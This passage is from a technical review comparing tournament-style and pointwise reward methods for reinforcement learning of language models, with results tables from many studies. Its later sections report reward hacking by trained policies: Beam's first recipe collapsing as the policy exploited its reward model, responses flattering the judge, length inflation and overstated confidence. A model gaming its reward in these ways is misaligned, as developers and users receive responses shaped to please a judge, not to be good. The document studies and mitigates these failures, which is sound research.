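| MatrixReward | Round-robin on each criterion | 63.02 | 49.84 |
| *RRC* | Round-robin, rewards from win rates | 61.79 | 48.04 |
| Pairwise Rank | Round-robin, rewards from ranks | 61.49 | 47.67 |
| "ArenaRL" | Round-robin in both orders, rewards from ranks | 58.62 | 47.04 |
| Tournament-GRPO | Knockouts with random draws | 57.82 | 46.58 |
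| DAPO | Pointwise scores | 56.09 | 39.93 |
| GRPO | Pointwise scores | 54.77 | 38.28 |

DAPO, a version of GRPO with several changes to sampling and to the limits on each update, was the best pointwise method for both policies.

The method labelled ArenaRL in the table is a round-robin. Shen and colleagues explain in an appendix that their version compares every pair in both orders and leaves out the seeded knockout. Its low score is therefore no evidence about seeded knockouts, although the table seems to reverse the earlier findings by ranking round-robins above both ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO.

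Scores in this table can vary for reasons other than the format. Pairwise Rank and the ArenaRL version both compare all 28 pairs and turn the results into ranks. The main difference is that Pairwise Rank asks the judge for a single preference, while the ArenaRL version asks for two scores and swaps the order of the responses. The ArenaRL version should be slightly more reliable because swapping cancels position bias, yet it finished 2.9 points lower with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 0.6 points. A gap of three points between reward methods may therefore reflect the wording of the judge's instructions, or chance.

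Tournament-GRPO scored 4.0 points below the best plain round-robin with Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points below it with Qwen2.5-7B. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap, because three of the seven people who wrote *MatrixReward* had also worked on Tournament-GRPO. The number of repeats might explain it, but the paper describes this setting as run-dependent and doesn't give its value. A single repeat would use seven comparisons, while the round-robin uses 28, so a lower score wouldn't be surprising.

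#### MatrixReward's own method

MatrixReward asks for a separate verdict on each of three to five criteria, so every response gets a win rate per criterion. It gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses clearly and don't duplicate other criteria, and combines these weights with ones set in advance. It then measures how far each response lies from an imaginary best response, which has the group's highest value on every criterion, and from an imaginary worst one. With D⁺ as the distance to the best and D⁻ as the distance to the worst, the reward is

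$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In the paper's example group of eight love poems, the best poem has D⁺ = 0.0133 and D⁻ = 0.2316, which gives it a reward of 0.95.

This takes about 112 calls per group and beats a plain round-robin by 1.2 points. Putting all criteria into one call per pair cuts the calls back to 28 and scores 62.23. A weighted average of the same win rates scored 59.83, less than a round-robin with one overall verdict per pair. The 1.2-point lead is uncertain because it comes from the best of 13 variants in the paper.

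### Ranking or comparing?

In a tournament, the judge sees responses side by side, and the reward keeps their order but discards the size of the differences. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested the second feature alone. They scored each of eight responses separately with an ordinary reward model, ranked the scores, and spread the advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. This involves no side-by-side comparisons during training, although the reward model had learned from pairs that people had ranked.

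In experiments on policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-5 compared policies trained on ranks with policies trained with plain GRPO for the same number of steps. It usually preferred the policy trained on ranks, with win rates mostly between 50% and 60%. Training on ranks also matched GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half the steps.

Part of this speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages always have a variance of 1, while evenly spaced values from +2 to −2 have a variance of

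$$\frac{4(N+1)}{3(N-1)}$$

For eight responses, this is about 1.71, so the typical advantage is 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this result and link it to faster learning and faster drift from the original model. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its own steps, would cancel some of the effect. A fair test would give both methods advantages of the same average size.

Shen and colleagues included GOPO in their rerun, which makes it possible to separate ranking from comparing:

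| What the judge does | Qwen3-8B, sizes kept | Qwen3-8B, ranks only | Qwen2.5-7B, sizes kept | Qwen2.5-7B, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each response alone | 54.77 | 53.53 | 38.28 | 34.85 |
| Compares all pairs | 61.79 | 61.49 | 48.04 | 47.67 |

Comparing responses side by side raised the average by 7 to 13 points, while converting ordinary scores into ranks, which takes much less computation, lowered it slightly in every case. The two pointwise results are not perfectly matched, because GRPO used one overall score and GOPO combined scores for several criteria. A language model's scores are also coarser than a reward model's, so they give ranking less information. Even so, the table is fairly strong evidence that side-by-side comparison accounts for most of the benefit in these runs.

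### Gains that depend on the test

The advantage of comparing is very uneven across the four benchmarks. This table sets the round-robin with win rates against DAPO, the best pointwise method:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, round-robin | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | Qwen2.5-7B, round-robin | Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 83.60 | 68.22 | 68.48 | 38.23 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 39.98 | 33.45 | 19.66 | 16.76 |
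| WildBench | 60.59 | 61.07 | 52.29 | 53.03 |
| WritingBench | 63.00 | 61.63 | 51.74 | 51.69 |

Nearly all the gain is on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and most of it is on AlpacaEval 2. In both tests, a judge compares the policy's answer with another model's, while the other two benchmarks normally grade each answer alone. Comparisons may detect real improvements that individual scores miss, in testing as in training. Alternatively, the policy may have learned what this particular judge prefers when it sees two answers side by side. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the same model was the judge in both training and testing.

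The experiments in *RRC* make it less likely that the gains from comparison training come only from a shared judge. The reward model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, did not grade the tests, and some tests had checkable answers. Replacing an ordinary reward model with a round-robin raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.2 to 38.7 and its WildBench score from 49.8 to 56.6. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42.0% to 46.4%, although the training prompts were mostly open-ended.

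#### One anchor or several

*RRC* also tests anchors more thoroughly than ArenaRL does. Its baseline compares each response with a single anchor from the current policy and uses the judge's stated probability of preferring the response as the reward. This baseline scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the round-robin scored 38.7. The round-robin also did better in ArenaRL's experiments, scoring 32.9 against 27.8 for a single anchor.

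The result changed when each response was compared with the same eight anchors, which were texts from an earlier, fixed model. Each win earned a reward. This format scored 39.4, slightly above the round-robin. It needs 64 comparisons, more than twice the round-robin's 28, but its reported training time was shorter, at 10.6 hours, including about an hour to prepare the anchors. With a smaller reward model, the round-robin scored higher, at 36.4 against 35.8, so the two formats are probably about equal.

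A single anchor that gives only a win or a loss splits a group of responses into two sets, as in the earlier example with response D. Eight anchors of varying quality allow nine different win counts. Because the anchors stay fixed while the policy improves, the average reward can rise. But a policy that beats all eight every time no longer receives any signal from them.

Extra judging alone does not seem to explain *RRC*'s gains. When the single-anchor baseline got as many judge calls as the other formats, it scored 32.8 with the smaller reward model, still well below the round-robin. As in the earlier replays, comparing responses with new opponents worked better than using the same calls to repeat comparisons.

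### Weighing the conflict over round-robins and knockouts

Zhang and colleagues found that a seeded knockout performed as well as a round-robin. Yang and colleagues found that repeated knockouts performed better than a round-robin, while Shen and colleagues found that they performed worse. The studies used different judge models and tasks, and research reports are far longer than chat answers. However, the theory doesn't predict that knockouts should do better on long reports. If anything, round-robins should do better when comparisons are harder, because each error does less damage.

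Position bias might have hurt the round-robin's results in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Their tournaments shuffle the responses before every round, partly to reduce this bias, but the paper mentions no shuffle for the round-robin. If the judge always read the pairs in their original order, the first response would have come first in all seven of its matches and the last response in none. Any preference for a position would then distort the whole ranking in the same direction for every prompt.

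More likely, the differences are too small for these experiments to measure. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, knockouts typically lead by about one point, but changing the number of repeats moves the scores by five or more. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the round-robin leads by 1.5 to 4 points, but two nearly identical round-robins in the same table differ by up to 2.9. If runs vary with a standard deviation of three points, a team would need about 35 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, and no team has come close to that number.

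The evidence that comparisons beat pointwise scores is much stronger. All three teams found this, as did *RRC*, with several policies and judges. The main exception is GDPO's result after two epochs, which suggests that some of the weakness of pointwise methods comes from how they combine criteria. GDPO did worse in Shen and colleagues' rerun, scoring 55.62, about six points below the plain round-robin.

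### Why the Swiss system did well in sport and poorly here

In the sports simulations of Sziklai and colleagues, the Swiss system ranked 32 players more accurately than a knockout with the same number of matches. In ArenaRL, however, Swiss tournaments produced a weaker policy overall than either form of knockout. This disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the Swiss policy trailed the seeded-knockout policy only on nearby search and was slightly ahead on the other four tasks.

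If the gap is real, field size is an obvious possible cause, because a Swiss tournament among only eight responses depends heavily on its tie-break. The Swiss tournament also uses two fewer comparisons than the seeded knockout.

A sports knockout counts only wins, but ArenaRL's seeded knockout also uses the judge's scores to seed responses and break ties. ArenaRL's Swiss version ignores those scores. If the judge's scores put all eight responses in the right order, the seeded knockout would rank them all correctly. The Swiss tournament in the earlier example put C behind E even though every verdict was right.

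ArenaRL's anchor format fits this explanation. It relies on scores alone and makes only seven comparisons, yet the policy trained with it came within half a point of the one trained with the Swiss format. A Swiss tournament that broke ties by average score would be a simple test of this explanation.

The judge's errors may also matter. Swiss pairing matches responses with equal records, which is efficient when errors are independent, as the simulations assume. But when the judge is a language model, position and style are most likely to decide the result in these pairs. The seeded knockout has more easy comparisons because its bracket starts by pairing the top seed with the bottom one.

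The two kinds of study also measure different things. Sziklai and colleagues counted misplaced pairs, while Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of one trained policy per format. A replay would make the results easier to compare without any training. A team could store all 28 verdicts and their scores for a few hundred groups, run each format on the same data, and count the pairs it orders differently from the round-robin.

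## Training experiments where a checker marks answers right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, a program can mark each response right or wrong. But when all eight responses to a prompt get the same mark, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge can still compare the reasoning in these responses, and two methods from 2026 use tournaments to do this.

### Groups with identical marks

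The problem arises when a prompt is too easy or too hard for the policy. If the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, eight independent responses all get the same mark in under 1% of groups. That share rises to 43% at a success rate of 90% or 10%, and to 66% at 95% or 5%. Zhou and colleagues found that all-wrong groups were common early in training and all-correct groups became more common as the policy improved. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medium-difficulty mathematics, and the share of groups with mixed marks fell from about 60% to 40%.

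*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training solely on 190 problems that a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates.

Developers can avoid groups with identical marks without using a judge. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two methods. DAPO drops these groups after generation and samples new prompts to fill the batch, while GRESO uses earlier results to predict which prompts to skip. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) skips any prompt whose responses were all correct for several epochs in a row. Larger groups also help, because 16 responses are less likely than eight to all get the same mark.

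### Reasoning Arena

In *Reasoning Arena* (June 2026), Zhou and colleagues keep these groups and send them to a judge. They trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, with the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2 as the main judge. The method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the checker marks each one.
2. If the marks differ, they serve as the rewards and the judge plays no part.
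3. If the marks are all the same, the judge compares responses in pairs. It sees the problem, the correct answer and two responses in random order, and it picks one or declares a tie.
4. Each response enters the tournament when it is finished. It meets three live opponents, which are the responses with the best, median and worst win rates so far.
5. After the last comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit turns the incomplete results into rewards.

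The second response to arrive has one possible opponent and the third has two. The other five have three each, so a group of eight takes at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons, against 28 for a round-robin.

These comparisons don't always settle the order, because two responses that both lose to the best and beat the median may never be compared with each other. Matches against the best and worst responses also tend to be predictable, so they provide less information. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every response a minimum number of matches and then pairs those with the closest scores, as in a Swiss tournament. This method is used to select among a model's own answers to mathematics and coding problems, and it improved accuracy by up to 10 points over scoring the answers separately. But it needs all the answers before it starts, whereas live opponents let judging begin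 while the policy is still writing.

#### Results and savings

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks: four in competition mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one in coding. The number of calls is averaged over all groups, including those never sent to the judge.

| Reward | Average score | Groups judged | Judge calls per group | Responses generated per step | Time per step, checker alone = 100 |
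|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 46.3 | 0% | 0 | 908 | 100 |
| Pointwise scores, all groups | 47.3 | 100% | 8.0 | 712 | 24 |
| Round-robin, all groups | 51.6 | 100% | 28.0 | 465 | 59 |
| Checker, with pointwise scores for uniform groups | 51.3 | 47% | 3.8 | 660 | 60 |
| Checker, with round-robin for uniform groups | 53.5 | 45% | 12.5 | 459 | 59 |
| Checker, with live opponents for uniform groups | 53.9 | 43% | 7.7 | 455 | 73 |

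Zhou and colleagues label the round-robin on all groups "ArenaRL", but, as in *MatrixReward*, that version leaves out Zhang and colleagues' seeded knockout.

The tournaments halved the number of responses generated, because the checker-only run discarded and replaced groups in which every answer got the same mark. They also cut the time per step, by 41% with a round-robin and 27% with live opponents. The live-opponent run took longer than the round-robin despite needing fewer comparisons, probably because its policy wrote longer responses. These figures exclude the hardware that runs the judge, which has 685 billion parameters while the policy has eight billion. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare their method with skipping unhelpful prompts in advance, which also reduces generation and needs no judge.

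Part of the large 7.6-point lead over the checker alone may come from a declining baseline. The checker-only policy often levelled off or got worse after early training, and the table gives final scores, so comparing each policy at its best point would probably narrow the gap.

#### Routing matters more than the format

Choosing which groups to send to the judge is called routing. Four of the runs make it possible to separate its effect from the effect of comparing responses:

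| What the judge does | Judges all groups | Judges only uniform groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each response alone | 47.3 | 51.3 |
| Compares all pairs | 51.6 | 53.5 |

Restricting the judge to uniform groups added 4.0 points with pointwise scores and 1.9 with a round-robin. The two pointwise runs also used different instructions, so 1.9 is the better estimate of the restriction's effect. The restriction could help because a round-robin can penalize correct responses in mixed groups. In a group with six correct responses and two wrong ones, the checker gives each correct response an advantage of +0.58. A round-robin leaves two of the correct responses below the average number of wins, even if the judge ranks every correct response above both wrong ones, so training discourages those two.

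Comparing pairs added 4.3 points without routing and 2.2 with it. These gains may overstate the value of comparisons, because the pointwise judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. Eight correct responses might all get a 1, which again leaves nothing to learn from. Consistent with this, routed pointwise scoring avoided only about half as much extra generation as the routed round-robin did.

Training with live opponents raised the average score only 0.4 points above the round-robin's. The score was 3.2 points lower than the round-robin's on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 4.4 points higher on the 2026 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, and the paper gives one result per method. The safest reading is that 18 comparisons did about as well as 28. It was just as hard to tell the formats apart in Yang and colleagues' experiments on open-ended tasks.

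#### What the judge rewards

When all the responses in a group are correct, the judge can reward better reasoning. One problem was to count the functions given by ln(x² + 1) that have the range {0, 1, 2}. Two responses gave the correct answer, nine, and the judge preferred the one that explained why the domain could contain no other points.

Using groups of wrong responses is harder to justify. In another example, the problem asks how many different final scores are possible in a ten-question quiz, and the correct answer is 27. One response guessed 41 with little reasoning. The other answered 20 because the number of possible scores seemed to be twice the number of questions. The judge preferred the second response, partly because 20 is closer to 27. But the pattern already fails at four questions, where nine scores are possible, and a closer answer doesn't make the reasoning better.

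The method also gives these preferences full weight. If a round-robin ranks eight wrong responses without ties, the top two get advantages of +1.53 and +1.09. Each right response in a group of four right and four wrong gets +1.00. Training can therefore encourage the best wrong answer to one problem more strongly than a right answer to another.

### Adding a ranking to the checker's mark

A developer can add the checker's and the judge's rewards instead of choosing between them for each group. Jia and colleagues do this for questions about images. A correct answer earns 1 from the checker plus a ranking score between −0.5 and +0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. Every correct answer therefore earns at least 0.5, more than any wrong one.

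Their results show why correct answers are worth ranking. Training with the checker alone raised the share of responses with a correct answer but reasoning that didn't support it from 2% to 6%. The final policy gave correct answers with consistent reasoning 47.4% of the time, about the same as before training. Adding pointwise scores raised this to 52.3%, and adding rankings raised it to 54.7%. They also tried four formulas for turning ranks into rewards, and the results differed by only 1.5 points.

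GRPO can discourage correct answers even when the rewards are in the right order. When a group has six correct answers ranked without ties and two wrong ones, Jia and colleagues' method gives the correct answers rewards from 1.5 down to 0.5. The group's average reward is 0.75, so the two lowest-ranked correct answers get negative advantages, as in the round-robin example.

Niu and colleagues correct this after computing the advantages. They add a ranking bonus of at most 0.1 to the checker's mark, then keep the advantage of a correct answer from falling below −0.001 and that of a wrong answer from rising above +0.001. In a group of eight correct answers, the top four are encouraged and the other four are left almost unchanged. In a group of eight wrong answers, the bottom four are discouraged and the best gets practically no encouragement.

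With groups of eight responses, the ranking method averaged 55.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for GRPO with the checker alone. With groups of 16, both scored 55.4%. Larger groups can therefore replace the ranking, but this requires generating twice as many responses.

### Coding agents that judge their own attempts

Behavioral Self-Rewarding (Wu et al., October 2026) applies the idea to agents that fix bugs in real software. The policy attempts each task eight times, and a set of tests marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The current policy then acts as the judge, which avoids training or running a separate model.

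The judge compares only attempts with the same outcome. In the main experiments it compares only failing ones, including those in groups where another attempt passed. It sees the task, a correct fix and a summary of each attempt's actions and their results, without the agent's private reasoning. The judge is instructed to decide which attempt made more progress towards the real bug and ran more useful checks.

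With fewer than five failing attempts, the judge compares every pair. With five or more, it follows a Swiss-like schedule that pairs attempts with similar numbers of wins and avoids rematches where possible. Eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28, in five rounds of four. Seven attempts need 15 instead of 21, and five need eight instead of ten, but six still need all 15. The largest reduction is therefore 29%, and the system has to wait for each round's results before it can pair the next. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy with the full round-robin, so the experiments don't show whether this schedule makes the rewards better or worse.

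#### Working through the bound

Each attempt's comparisons produce a value q between −1 and +1, from the fitted strengths and the adjustments described earlier. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q & \text{if the attempt passes} \\ a_0 q & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where a₁ and a₀ set the largest correction for each outcome. A passing attempt earns at least 1 − a₁ and a failing one at most a₀, so every pass stays above every fail as long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1. In the main setting, a₀ is 0.15 and a₁ is 0. A pass earns exactly 1, and a fail earns between −0.15 and +0.15, so the gap between them is at least 0.85. If both corrections were 0.15, the gap would still be at least 0.70.

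Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, with no division by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail and the best one has q = 1, its advantage is about +0.17. A lone passing attempt gets +1.00, so ranking failures has a much weaker effect than finding a solution. This is a sensible difference from Zhou and colleagues' method, which gives full-size advantages even when every attempt in a group gets the same mark.

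Even with the bound, training can encourage a failed attempt. If only one attempt passes and the best failure has q = 1, that failure gets an advantage of +0.03 instead of the usual −0.14. If two pass, it gets −0.11. The exception is small and arises only on tasks the policy rarely solves, where encouraging a near miss may be useful.

#### Results on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, and SWE-bench-Live Lite has 300. The table shows the percentage of issues solved, with the standard deviation across three evaluation runs.

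| Policy and training steps | Verified, tests alone | Verified, with self-judging | Live Lite, tests alone | Live Lite, with self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 ± 0.5 | 33.2 ± 1.4 | 7.1 ± 0.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.0 | 6.3 ± 0.3 | 8.1 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 ± 1.7 | 35.5 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.9 | 8.6 ± 0.5 |

Self-judging did better in every comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains with the smaller policy are about 2.5 to 3 times their standard error, while the gain with the larger policy is about equal to its standard error. These standard errors come from evaluating the same trained policy three times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. On a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, self-judging also scored higher in all three settings, but by only two to four successes in 267 attempts.

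Self-judging increased training time by about 20%. The smaller policy solved more issues after 270 steps with self-judging than after 400 steps without it, so longer training doesn't seem to explain the gain.

Ranking passing attempts along with failing ones did not help. The trained model solved 33.2% of issues when only failing attempts were ranked and 33.1% when both kinds were ranked, while the share of issues solved in at least one of three tries fell from 46.6% to 44.6%. This suggests caution about ranking groups where every answer is correct, as *Reasoning Arena* does, although results may differ between coding agents and mathematics.

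The judge was unreliable. Wu and colleagues regularly compared 200 of its verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. The F1 score for agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random choices, and later in training it fell somewhat. Singh and colleagues address this weakness by training one model both to solve problems and to compare its own solutions, so that its judging improves along with its answers.

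The judge's access to a correct fix also makes the gains harder to interpret. A fix can show which file contains the bug, information the policy can't get from a failed test result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from comparing attempts. Repeating the run without showing the judge the fix would help separate the two effects.

### Comparing with a random order

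Any ranking, even a meaningless one, gives nonzero advantages to a group of responses that the checker marked identically. A gain over training with the checker alone therefore doesn't prove that the judge ranked the responses well.

Random rewards can improve some models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 on their own answers to arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned at random. Over 16 runs each, a version from the end of the main stage of pretraining gained an average of 0.6 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while a slightly later version gained 13.7 points from 13.5%. Since the rewards didn't depend on which answers were correct, they argue that the training made better use of abilities the later version already had. A random-reward control therefore has to use the same policy as the main experiment.

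Wu and colleagues ran such a control with Qwen3-14B, drawing random corrections from the same range as the real ones. The policy trained with random corrections solved 30.9% of issues, compared with 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% with self-judging, so the content of the ranking clearly mattered in this experiment. The share of issues solved in at least one of three tries was 42.8% with random corrections, compared with 45.0% with tests alone.

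Niu and colleagues got a different result when they kept correct answers above wrong ones but randomised the order within each set. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with the checker alone averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and their trained ranking model 38.0%. The random order achieved about 70% of the ranking model's gain over the checker alone. A likely reason is their limit on advantages. When every answer in a group is correct, training encourages some answers and discourages almost none, whatever their order, so it reinforces correct answers in general.

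*Reasoning Arena* has no such limit, so a random order would encourage and discourage correct answers equally on average. The same explanation is therefore unlikely to apply, but Mao and colleagues' results show that random rewards can help even when it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues don't report a run with a random order, so it is unknown how much of the gain from routing depends on the judge's verdicts.

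## What goes wrong when policies are trained to win comparisons

A benchmark measures a judge's mistakes on a fixed set of responses. Training is a harder test because it makes the responses the judge prefers more common, including those it prefers by mistake. Comparison rewards are therefore open to reward hacking too, and the most detailed public account of this comes from a full-scale commercial training run.

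### Three versions of Beam's reward

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a 501-billion-parameter model built by Reflection. To improve the model's open-ended conversation, Reflection compared each response with a fixed anchor response written by another model. A judge considered nine attributes, such as correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the response to strongly in favour. The verdict was then converted into a reward between 0 and 1.

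The team found two alternatives worse. Pointwise scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. Preference logits, the raw numbers behind the judge's choice, gave almost the maximum reward during training even when responses differed only slightly in quality or not at all.

Squeezing the quality scores together matters partly because Beam's reward also subtracted a penalty for length, which would then have had more influence on the total reward.

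The first version of the recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second version used stronger judges and anchors, but its progress levelled off early. After the team fixed the reward hacks, the third version improved throughout training. The team measured progress with a separate judge, calibrated on human preferences, that compared each candidate with six other models on 455 prompts.

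The finished model's rating implied that it would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, 56.5% of the time. Human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time, so the final gain did not come only from exploiting the judge. But the judges and the anchors changed together, and the report doesn't separate their effects. The starting model also mattered. Rewriting the reasoning in its earlier training examples didn't change its initial rating but made the rating rise much faster under the same reward.

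Reflection's team also had to keep the anchors hard to beat. Anchors that were too easy lost to nearly every response from the start, and anchors from mid-sized models did too by the end of training.

Every two weeks, people judged responses from the latest checkpoints on 200 to 300 prompts, and the team used the results to recalibrate its judges. At first, people's preferences depended most on how fully a response covered the request, but as the model improved, focus mattered more. A judge calibrated only on early checkpoints might have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to care more about focus.

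The model began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation because tasks in a different part of the training required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The team added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, and multiplied their results into the preference reward, so a response that beat the anchor could still lose reward for padding or evasion. The needless questions became less common.

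### Other developers' comparison rewards

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model that judges its own responses in pairs. Moonshot's team kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that its judgement on subjective tasks would improve too. To stop responses from flattering the judge, they also wrote rules against opening with praise for the user or the question and against explaining why the response is good. Beam's graders also penalise responses that explain their own merits.

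Moonshot's rules also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the team warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. Because judges reward a confident tone too readily, a rule against one kind of appeal to the judge can encourage another.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses a format that none of the earlier experiments tested. With 16 responses per prompt, a round-robin would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA's team instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons, each judged in both orders. The judge scores both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate preference verdict breaks ties. Each response's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The ring links all 16 responses, but each result affects only the two responses compared, so the method is closer to pointwise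 scoring with two reference texts than to a tournament.

*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model with a simpler anchor format, in which a response earns a reward only if it beats a reference answer. Its developers report broad gains on benchmarks after this stage.

Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaRL on business data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. For place searches with clear success criteria, they report "a 75% to 83% gain in search accuracy", which presumably means a rise from 75% to 83%. On open-ended travel planning, the "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80%. They don't define this metric, give the number of requests or compare the result with pointwise training on the same data. The method seems useful outside its own benchmark, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the tournament.

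### Why length needs a penalty

Beam has a length penalty because its judge preferred longer responses. Other developers handle length differently. *SERL* (2025) uses a round-robin but counts only comparisons between responses of similar length, and gives shorter winners more reward. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* gives the most reward to the shortest winner. Moonshot's team set a token limit for each type of task and penalised responses that exceeded it.

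Comparisons may make length bias a worse problem in one respect. A pointwise score has a ceiling, so a policy that already gets full marks gains nothing by writing more. In a tournament among the policy's own responses, a judge that favours length will prefer 1,100 words to 1,000, and later 1,200 to 1,100, so the policy can keep gaining reward by writing more as long as its responses differ in length.

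Responses can grow longer even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge. In NVIDIA's run, most of the growth was in the model's private reasoning, which the judge wasn't shown, so the team treats it as wasted computation rather than reward hacking. To correct it, they rescale lengths within each group so that the shortest reasoning gets half a point more than the longest, and they do the same for the final answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each get another half point if the response's quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

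Like ranking, this correction doesn't account for the size of differences. The half-point difference stays the same whether the longest reasoning is ten times as long as the shortest or only ten words longer. A penalty proportional to length, like Beam's, avoids this problem but requires the developer to decide how much to deduct per word.

### Win rates and scores in a long run

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether comparisons resist reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on short fiction, using groups of eight responses and a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. When the judge gave pointwise scores against a fixed list of criteria, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve.

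One method uses round-robin win rates and adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. Averaged over five runs, the trained model's win rate against the starting model reached about 75% by step 1,300, while pointwise training levelled off early at 55% to 65%.

Separate runs show which part of the method mattered. GPT-5.2 judged all three tests. The first two compare stories with the starting model's, and the third, LechMazur, scores each story against 18 criteria.

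| Training reward | FictionBench, win rate | Creative Writing v3, win rate | LechMazur, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Round-robin, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Round-robin, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

The round-robin added 7 to 18 points on the tests that compare stories but less than 2 points on the one that scores them. In Shen and colleagues' rerun, most of the gain was also on tests that use comparisons. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's 59% of the time, yet gave them a slightly lower average score, 40.0 against 40.8. The other two judges scored the full method's stories higher than the starting model's. Professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, so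 the improvement is not confined to language-model judges. But they compared it only with the starting model, not with a policy trained on scores.

On medical questions, the round-robin's advantage nearly disappeared. With criteria added gradually, training on win rates improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for pointwise scores. Motwani and colleagues point out that medical criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check. The judge's scores are therefore already accurate, so comparisons add less information.

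A policy trained on win rates can still over-optimise. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion at a time, apparently with the same win-rate reward, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined, so they change the criteria every 100 steps. They argue that a comparison is harder to exploit because the opponents improve along with the policy. This helps when scores would otherwise reach a ceiling, but if all the opponents are learning the same trick, the responses that take it furthest still earn the most reward.

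### What a relative reward leaves out

A round-robin's average win rate is always one half, so it would not show a collapse like the one in Beam's first recipe. A reward that can rise may also mislead, as it did in Motwani and colleagues' pointwise run. Developers therefore need a measure separate from the training reward, and if that measure relies on a judge with the same preferences as the training judge, they also need human evaluation.

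A tournament also rewards the best response in a bad group. This can help a model that starts out weak. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on nearby search without first showing it worked examples, and its score rose from 0 to 71% by step 160, so the judge could evidently recognise progress among poor attempts. The danger is that the judge may reward a failed response for being more convincing than the others when it is no better, as with the wrong answers in *Reasoning Arena*.

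Wu and colleagues note that comparisons lack a quality scale that applies across tasks, and suggest combining them with absolute scores. In preliminary experiments, they separately tested two alternatives, absolute scoring and ranking a whole group at once, and neither clearly helped. A combined reward would help when only some responses in a group have a flaw. But if all eight responses share the flaw, GRPO's normalisation cancels the penalty. To make a bad group count for less, the developer has to shrink its advantages after normalisation or skip the group.

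Most formats also rank responses that are equally good. If the judge always chooses the more confident one, the policy learns to sound confident, and such biases probably determine more of the reward as the responses become more alike. As one remedy, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement* removes tied responses from the update.

### Stronger judges and faster exploitation

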